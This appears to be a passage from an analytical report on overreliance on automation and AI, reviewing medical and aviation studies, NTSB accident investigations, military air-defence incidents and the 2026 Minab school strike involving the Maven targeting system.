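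Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, so a failure to learn to work unaided can't explain the decline.

But the study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because it was observational and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the researchers didn't adjust for. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

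Even if it did, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Detecting an adenoma requires searching the bowel thoroughly and recognising the growth, and the detection rate doesn't separate the two. Doctors who had got used to the AI pointing out growths might search less actively without it but still recognise an adenoma if they looked straight at it. The early flight-simulator experiments found a similar after-effect in people who were used to software of constant reliability. These people had used it for only a couple of hours, so habit is a more likely explanation than lost skill.

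Researchers could test this by showing the same doctors short recordings and telling them exactly where to look. If the doctors recognised adenomas as well as before, the problem would be how they searched. Researchers could also follow the doctors after the AI was withdrawn to see how much practice they needed for their detection to recover.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying the amount of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these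 mental tasks.

This suggests that regular manual practice may preserve the physical skill of flying but not the thinking that has to go with it. The two kinds of loss can also be connected, because a pilot who stops following the flight while the automation is on loses situation awareness then and gets less practice at the reasoning needed to regain it.

### Does the team still come out ahead?

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed. These declines were most likely when a machine went from helping people understand a situation to recommending or choosing what to do.

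The meta-analysis summarised findings largely by whether they were statistically significant, so it doesn't give a failure rate at which the costs outweigh the benefits. The trade-off may also be weaker among professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found no such trade-off among trained operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Their result is a good reason not to assume that every increase in automation makes failures harder to handle.

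Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

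Overreliance can't be the only reason why a team does worse than its AI, because someone who accepted every answer would do exactly as well as the AI. People must sometimes reject answers that are right. The product m × c leaves this out. If r is the share of the risks caught by the machine that the person wrongly dismisses, the team's miss rate becomes

m × c + (1 − m) × r

Based on the circuit-board figures, a person and the robot together would miss more defects than the robot alone if the person removed more than about 3.6% of the robot's correct marks. The robot makes so many correct marks that losing even a small share of them would outweigh the extra defects the person finds. Making people more suspicious of a good machine can therefore increase the number of risks that go undetected.

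The experiments in Vaccaro's analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they don't cover recent AI agents. They also mostly measured average performance on individual tasks, which is weak evidence about rare failures that end a mission. A team that does slightly better on every ordinary task can still have a worse record overall if it handles one serious failure badly.

The result also depends on how people and AI divide the work. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of people working alone. When the AI decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided the remaining 280, accuracy rose to 89.3%. People improved the result because they judged only the cases in which they were better than the AI and could not overrule it in the others.

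Overall accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the AI gave the raters search results and evidence for those 280 sentences. But as the raters gained practice, this help stopped making a difference, and help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. An organisation that tests an aid only on new staff may therefore keep using it after it has started to make them less accurate.

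## What have transport accident investigations found?

In most experiments on overreliance, participants who missed a failure lost only points. Accident investigators study failures that damaged ships and killed people, and they can often recover recordings of what the machine did and where its operator was looking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of serious transport accidents. In 1997 it blamed overreliance on automation for a ship's grounding, and in 2026 it did so for two car crashes.

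### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

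Soon after the ship left Bermuda, around midday on 9 June, its GPS receiver lost satellite signals because the antenna had come away from its cable (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its compass heading. Wind and current gradually make this estimate wrong.

The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp, and from then on its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. It could also have set off an external alarm, but no one had connected one. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions, so the ship appeared to follow its planned track while it drifted off course.

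The officers used the GPS to mark the ship's position on a chart every hour. They also had a radar display with a map of the planned track. The chart, the map and the autopilot matched because they all depended on the same faulty GPS receiver. The bridge had an independent source as well, a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position from radio stations on land. After the grounding, it showed the ship's true position.

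The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that their positions were about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the grounding, because if the GPS error grew steadily, it would have been about 14 miles by 17:00. Even a one-mile gap was more than three times what the ship's navigator said he would expect near the American coast. The chief officer may have misread the Loran-C or misremembered the comparison, much as pilots in Mosier's experiment remembered cues that had not been there.

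In the last few hours, there were several other signs that the ship was off course:

- **18:45:** The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. He told the master (the captain) that the ship had passed the buoy, but not that he hadn't seen it, and the master didn't ask.
- **About 20:30:** Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights. The second officer, who was now in charge of the watch, acknowledged the reports and did nothing. Radio towers on Nantucket have red lights that ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see.
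- **21:45 and 22:00:** The master asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy. He said yes both times, although he hadn't. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that the radar might have missed the buoy.
- **Soon after 22:10:** A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer again took no action.

The second officer had evidence against the GPS position, so his error was not simply a failure to look. When the buoy didn't appear, he doubted the radar instead of the GPS, which is an example of automation bias. He had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. Just before the ship grounded at 22:25, the master switched on a second radar at the 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away.

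The master had checked the ship's progress repeatedly, but he relied on the chart, the radar map and his officers' reports of buoys that neither officer had identified by eye. His checks therefore added little protection against a GPS failure.

The NTSB attributed the grounding to the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, the second officer's failure to act on the cues, the company's inadequate training of its officers, and flaws in the system's design and operating procedures. None of the four officers had previously served on a ship with such a system. The second officer had stood watch alone after three weeks of on-the-job training.

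### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines the crash. The car was a modified Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to supervise it.

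The system tracked objects with a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But Fortune (2019), citing the investigators' documents, reported that Uber had not programmed it to recognise and react to jaywalkers. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that Uber had also not designed its braking to avoid an imminent collision. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but METRO Magazine reported that these were off while Uber's system was running. This left the operator as the only check on the system.

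The operator was looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. The NTSB found that she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), or about 17 metres per second. The main problem was that she looked up too late, not that she reacted slowly, since she began to steer within about a second of looking up.

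The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, and Transport Topics reported that ineffective oversight was among the causes. A camera inside the car had recorded the operator looking away, but such a camera can help prevent a crash only if someone acts on earlier recordings or a warning sounds during the drive.

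### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise system steers and controls a car's speed. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but they must still watch the road and be ready to take over. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that neither the drivers nor the cars had braked or steered to avoid the collisions.

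Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it would not slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason can also cause a crash. The owner's manual warned drivers to keep their eyes on the road, but it did not specifically mention this limit. Emergency braking was a separate system, and Ford told investigators that it did not expect current emergency braking systems to react to a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night.

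On 24 February in San Antonio, one of the Fords hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h). The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. Police found no signs that the Ford driver was intoxicated. He had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station.

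A driver who takes two seconds to respond and then brakes as hard as a car like this can on a dry road needs about 130 metres to stop from that speed, which is the distance the car covered in the last four seconds. The driver could therefore have stopped in time if he had noticed the Honda at any point in the eight seconds before that.

A camera tracked where he was looking, and the car warned him if he looked away from the road for more than five seconds. It warned him 29 seconds before the crash and again eight seconds before it. The second warning means he had been looking away since at least 13 seconds before the crash, before the Honda came into clear view. He still had about 270 metres to react when that warning sounded.

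In the last five seconds, he looked mostly at the screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. The NTSB gives his total time looking at the road as at most 0.4 seconds in one part of its report and about one second in another. His last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system still classified him as attentive throughout, because any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset its five-second timer. Someone who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds would be watching the road only 4% of the time and would never get a warning.

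A glance that short is probably not enough to notice an unexpected hazard. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study in which people briefly watched road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The driver later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed this, since he kept looking up.

In Philadelphia on 3 March, a Ford travelling at about 72 mph (116 km/h) through roadworks with a 45 mph limit hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down vehicle. The drivers of both stopped vehicles died. The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the state's legal limit of 0.08, and found that cannabis might have added to her impairment.

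The monitoring system had warned the driver 26 seconds before the crash, but it classified her as attentive for the final five seconds because she was facing the windscreen. A photograph from the system's camera two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in front of them.

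She had less time to react than the driver in San Antonio. The stopped car was in view for about five seconds at her speed, and would have been for nearly eight at the speed limit. Another car between them swerved away at the last moment, so she may have seen the stopped car for less time than that. The Ford's sensors identified it only 0.4 seconds before the impact, with a confidence score of zero out of five. Emergency braking required a score of five.

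The NTSB concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise led to the drivers' distraction in both crashes. For the Philadelphia crash, it also named the driver's impairment as part of the probable cause, and it listed her speed and Ford's failure to limit that speed adequately as contributing factors. It asked Ford to make the monitoring system detect repeated short distractions and phones held in the driver's line of sight. Newsday reported that the Philadelphia driver was charged with homicide while driving under the influence and that the case was still pending.

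According to Skores in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford's point about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because Ford had chosen the 65 mph cut-off and the 0.2-second reset. With those settings, a car with no defects could fail to respond to a stationary vehicle and classify a distracted driver as attentive.

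### Time, people and monitoring

| | *Royal Majesty* | Tempe | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in which someone could have noticed | More than 30 hours | Seconds | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds or less |
| People who could have noticed | Four officers, plus lookouts | One operator | One driver | One driver |
| Provision for monitoring | Hourly position checks, a second receiver, visits by the master | An operator and an interior camera | A camera with a five-second timer | A camera with a five-second timer |
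| Main weakness | The checks relied on one receiver | Ineffective oversight of testing | Brief glances reset the timer | Looking at a phone could count as looking at the road |

The *Royal Majesty* ran aground even though it had far more time and more people than any of the cars. For more than 30 hours, the officers plotted positions from the same GPS receiver. A single careful comparison with the Loran-C late in the voyage would probably have exposed the error. Adding another officer who also relied on the GPS would have helped much less.

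The drivers, by contrast, had no time to discover that the automation had failed and then investigate. From the driver's seat, a car that has detected an obstacle but has not yet started braking looks the same as a car that has detected nothing. By the time the driver is sure the car won't brake, it may be too late to stop, so the driver has to be watching the road before there is any sign of trouble.

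The forms of overreliance also differ. The second officer discounted evidence that contradicted the GPS, while the Tempe operator and the San Antonio driver mostly weren't watching the road. The Philadelphia driver was facing forward but probably looking at her phone, and even if she did see the stopped car, alcohol may have slowed her response. A warning that makes people look up would not have helped the second officer much, since the officer needed a reason to distrust the GPS.

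### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators start with trips that ended badly, and they have no similar record of trips on which drivers looked away for just as long and arrived safely. The gaze data from San Antonio therefore can't show how dangerous looking away for that long is on an average trip, or how common it is among BlueCruise users.

The record of crashes is incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. One of the San Antonio car's recording modules had stored nothing about the crash. Ford reported 35 incidents involving its partial automation to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. No one can calculate a reliable crash rate from these figures without knowing how many crashes went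 unreported and how far people drove with the system on.

Hindsight is also a problem, because once we know that a ship ran aground, every missed cue looks like an obvious warning. The cues on the *Royal Majesty* came hours apart, and some had an innocent explanation. At 20:42, for instance, a fishing crew tried to radio a cruise ship to say that the ship was in an unusual place. The US Coast Guard judged that the call conveyed no urgency and would not have alerted the second officer to any danger.

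Other drivers faced the same hazards, with mixed results. In San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford, who was controlling her speed manually, changed lanes and avoided the Honda. This supports the NTSB's view that an attentive driver could have reacted in time. In Philadelphia, the driver who swerved around the stopped cars lost control and hit the barriers. The hazard was evidently difficult even for someone who saw it, although investigators don't know how fast she was going or how attentive she was.

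It is harder still to show that automation caused the inattention. Dekker and Hollnagel objected that investigators often infer complacency from the accident itself. The San Antonio gaze data avoid this circularity, because they show where the driver was looking before the crash. But people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand. The NTSB inferred overreliance from the warnings, the driver's long glances away and his familiarity with the system. That inference is plausible, since it's difficult to steer by hand while looking away for five seconds at a time. However, there is no record of how he behaved without BlueCruise.

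The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence of overreliance, because a drunk driver going 27 mph over the limit might well have crashed without a hands-free system. Roughly 30% of US traffic deaths from 2020 to 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol impairment, and most of the impaired drivers presumably had no such system.

Accident reports also leave out the accidents that automation prevents. The NTSB cites research that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes. The evidence for partial automation, which steers and controls speed together, is less favourable. In a 2024 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars with partial automation to similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, and found that the partially automated cars did not have a lower crash rate. The cars studied were Nissans and BMWs from 2013 to 2019, so the result may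 not apply to newer systems.

On 16 November 2026, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee published a briefing on accidents in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. About 40 happen in a typical year, and roughly half are fatal. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the committee credited technology that improves pilots' situation awareness with helping to reduce these accidents, but also found that automation had contributed to some.

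An autopilot can hold heading or altitude while ice builds up on the aircraft, its fuel tanks become unbalanced or a sensor gives false readings. The pilot may notice nothing until the autopilot can no longer keep control, which is the danger Bainbridge described in process plants. Some autopilots in small aircraft also can't combine the aircraft's position with terrain information, so they may hold a course towards a hill.

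The briefing's main accident figures, which also appear in an earlier safety sheet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, come from a study of 41 accidents. Eleven of these happened after pilots who were flying by sight continued into weather that required instruments, and all 11 were fatal. The figures show how deadly that decision is, but not how often an autopilot contributed to it. To estimate automation's net effect, researchers would need to compare accident rates among similar pilots on similar flights with and without it.

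## What is known about overreliance in military operations?

Armed forces faced overreliance in air defence long before they had AI that helped choose targets. A crew may have a minute or less to decide whether a mark on a radar screen is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft, and the system has usually already labelled it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors.

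One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to base. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing.

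The crew had little evidence that the classification was wrong. The Tornado had not answered the query, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given the crew a fuller picture of the airspace. The easiest way to check was to wait, but waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile. It is therefore unclear whether the crew relied on Patriot too much, given what they knew in that minute.

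The case against the Army's preparation of the crew is stronger. The inquiry found that their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) make a similar criticism of Army policy as a whole in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, so Patriot would fire unless somebody stopped it. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

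In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the Patriot friendly-fire incidents to a series of human and mechanical failures. It found fault with the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

Drills in which every alert is a real attack can lead a crew to overestimate how often the system is right. In a hypothetical example, an air-defence battery tracks ten enemy missiles and 5,000 friendly aircraft. It recognises every missile but mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, so five of its 15 missile alerts are false, whereas a crew trained only on such drills has never seen a false alert.

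In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement before it fired, but this did not prevent the error. Kahn and colleagues cite one researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in practice fully automated.

### What the Navy did differently

Like Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis ship-defense system can identify a threat and fire without human input while a person watches and can stop it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems because the habits around them differ greatly even though their automation is very similar.

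On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft may malfunction, and tells crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But it also requires them to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. Doubting the equipment does not help much if the crew has no time to look for other evidence.

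In contrast to the Army's overreliance on Patriot, the Navy's most notorious error with Aegis was, in effect, to rely on the system less than its performance warranted. In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The later analysis found that Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

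This comparison shows that doctrine and training can change who identifies contacts, but not that the Navy's approach is safer. It rests on a handful of disasters, 15 years apart, with no count of how many contacts each service identified correctly. The missions also differ, since Patriot crews often face ballistic missiles that leave them hardly any time. The Navy manual came three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it is not direct evidence of how that crew had trained.

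### A little knowledge of AI

Training might also affect reliance by changing what people know about AI in general. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment on how knowledge of AI relates to reliance, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from either an AI or a human analyst.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Task difficulty, self-confidence and the source of the advice also made a difference.

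A short introductory course on AI could make overreliance worse among soldiers if the same pattern holds for them, but the experiment doesn't show that it would. The researchers could randomly assign the advice people saw, but not how much they already knew about AI, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways. The participants were also ordinary adults answering a survey. They hadn't spent months using a system that was nearly always right, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft.

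### A school on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. (Other counts run from 156 deaths to more than 170.)

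The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. According to Military Times, the school also had its own website. The US military's target database still listed the site as a military facility.

An American analyst had noticed changes at the building in 2019, but the information got lost, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The database's automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

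The site then went into the Maven Smart System with the wrong classification. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff select targets and plan strikes. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that with Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists had taken several minutes instead of the hours staff used to need.

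Accounts differ on what language models contributed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) says Claude was used to scan and summarise documents. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing reported so far establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

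### Overreliance or human error?

The claim that overreliance contributed comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, had relied too much on the AI in Maven. These personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir denies any responsibility for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

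If staff skipped a check because they wrongly thought Maven was doing it, that would be overreliance by any definition, and the result would be an omission error. But the officials also blamed rushed planning, gaps in information about the site, and cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced headcount across several of these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and it's unclear whether one would have raised doubts about this target.

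Albergotti argued in March that human error was to blame. His sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists years ahead of a war. The compound was a fixed site and had probably been on such a list for a long time. Human reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the last day or two before an attack, but unless they compared new images with old ones, they had little reason to doubt that it was military. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

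The two explanations are compatible. People left the wrong entry in the database, and it would have been there even without Maven. Overreliance could only help explain why nobody caught the error before the strike. Albergotti's article appeared six months before the officials gave their account, so it isn't a response to their claim about what Centcom staff expected from the software.

The best reason to doubt that Maven changed the outcome is that staff had already looked at this building several times and left its entry unchanged. Reliance on the software mattered little if a slower process without Maven would also have missed the school, but it mattered a great deal if someone would otherwise have searched for the site and found the school's website. To tell which is more likely, investigators would need to know how many other outdated targets reviewers removed before the strikes, and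 how many they used to remove in campaigns without Maven.

Speed alone could plausibly be a cause, because people with no time to check may skip it even if they distrust the machine. But a basic check of 1,000 targets, at ten minutes each, would have taken only about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Verifying a building properly may take much longer, but a ten-minute search might have been enough to find this school. The loss from a mistake was so large that such a check would have been worth making even if very few entries were wrong.

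Another report complicates the claim that people were waiting for a warning. According to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and has an obvious interest in the story. If the report is right and one of those warnings covered Minab, people overrode a machine's warning, which is not overreliance. Both accounts could still be true if the warnings appeared in a system other than Maven, or if the commanders who saw them were not the staff who expected Maven to catch errors.

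Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Centcom has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes may well catch errors like the one at Minab, but they also give staff more reason to expect the software to find them.

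### What the official inquiries have found

The Pentagon has not published its findings. A preliminary internal inquiry found the United States responsible for the strike, as NPR confirmed in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The full investigation began in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months.

In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the strike report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) summarized reporting by The Atlantic that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike.

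According to the Los Angeles Times, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had fallen short of its obligation to verify whether the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The finding does not establish that reliance on AI caused the inadequate verification.

The claim of overreliance at Minab comes from anonymous officials with direct knowledge of the inquiry, and no published official finding confirms it. These officials are better placed to know than outside commentators, but they may have reasons to emphasise some causes over others, and nobody outside the investigation can yet check their account against the evidence.

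### Maven's early years

Maven was in use long before the war with Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained AI to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined what happened after the military began using Maven in Somalia. Shabibi wrote the analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties.

Shabibi, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, writes that Maven arrived at a base in Somalia in December 2017. He reports that civilian harm increased after that, and that there is no evidence that the technology reduced harm. The second claim is more modest and easier to defend. Advocates say that AI makes targeting more accurate, and it's reasonable to ask them for evidence. The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), goes further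 and suggests that AI caused the deaths.

Comparing the periods before and after December 2017 can't support that conclusion by itself, because other things changed around the same time. In March 2017, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have increased civilian deaths with or without Maven. Investigators may also have become better at recording casualties.

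The apparent effect of AI on civilian harm also depends on whether one counts total deaths or deaths per strike. Suppose that 10 strikes kill 10 civilians in one year, and 40 strikes kill 20 in the next. Civilian deaths have doubled, but deaths per strike have halved. People could cite these figures as evidence that AI makes each strike more precise or that it increases the killing. Both claims could be true if AI finds targets faster and so makes more strikes possible.

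To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would need to compare the strikes it assisted with similar strikes it didn't. Information about which strikes it assisted is mostly secret. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms remains classified.

Even good evidence that Maven increased civilian deaths would not show that overreliance caused the increase. Shabibi describes a strike that illustrates this difficulty, carried out in Syria in 2019 during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat later said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

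On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a person made the disputed judgement that the people in it were a threat. The commander may have given the vehicle more weight because Maven had detected it, much as people in the cueing experiments concentrated on whatever the arrow pointed to. He may also have treated any vehicle near the raid as dangerous, however he had learned of it. Finding out would require a record of what he knew and what else he checked before the attack.

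### Does human approval show control?

The Pentagon has responded to concerns about AI in targeting by saying that people make the decisions. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with its human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. A 2023 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

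At a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September 2026, several witnesses argued that human approval is not enough. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as Military Times reported. She argued that a person can have the final say and still lack the information to recognise a bad recommendation, the time to investigate it or the ability to challenge it. Someone who supervises several AI systems at once may have even less chance to step in before harm occurs.

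The commission opened the hearing with the story of an American squad leader who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk in 2004. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The squad leader could see the men directly and had the authority to stop his soldiers, while a person approving a list of buildings on a screen may know far less about who is inside.

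Mysyshyn's argument doesn't contradict the Pentagon's position on responsibility. A commander who approves a strike is responsible for it whether they studied the evidence or only glanced at it. But that responsibility is a poor guide to whether the approval would have stopped a mistake. In the Patriot shootdowns, a person who confirmed an engagement in semi-automatic mode was formally in control but still confirmed the machine's error.

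Other witnesses warned against blaming AI for everything that goes wrong. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, and that people decide how much civilian harm to accept before any machine makes a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought policymakers should worry less about how autonomous a system is and more about how it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions.

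The military could collect some of the disputed facts. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved in an incident. Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to review its strikes to find out how often AI-assisted systems had correctly identified the intended target.

Both proposals would help establish how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong, but a review that looked only at completed strikes would leave out the errors that people caught. If reviewers approve 1,000 recommendations and ten turn out to be wrong, they may have caught 90% of the errors by rejecting another 90 wrong recommendations, or they may have caught none. To tell the difference, the Pentagon would also have to record which recommendations people rejected and find out how many of those were wrong.

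## Do people oversee AI agents attentively?

People who supervise AI agents often see the work only once it is finished, whereas a pilot can check an autopilot's heading against a map during the flight. For example, when a programmer asks for a new feature, the agent plans the change, edits the files, runs tests and fixes any failures. Some minutes later, the programmer receives code they did not write and may not have followed as it was being written.

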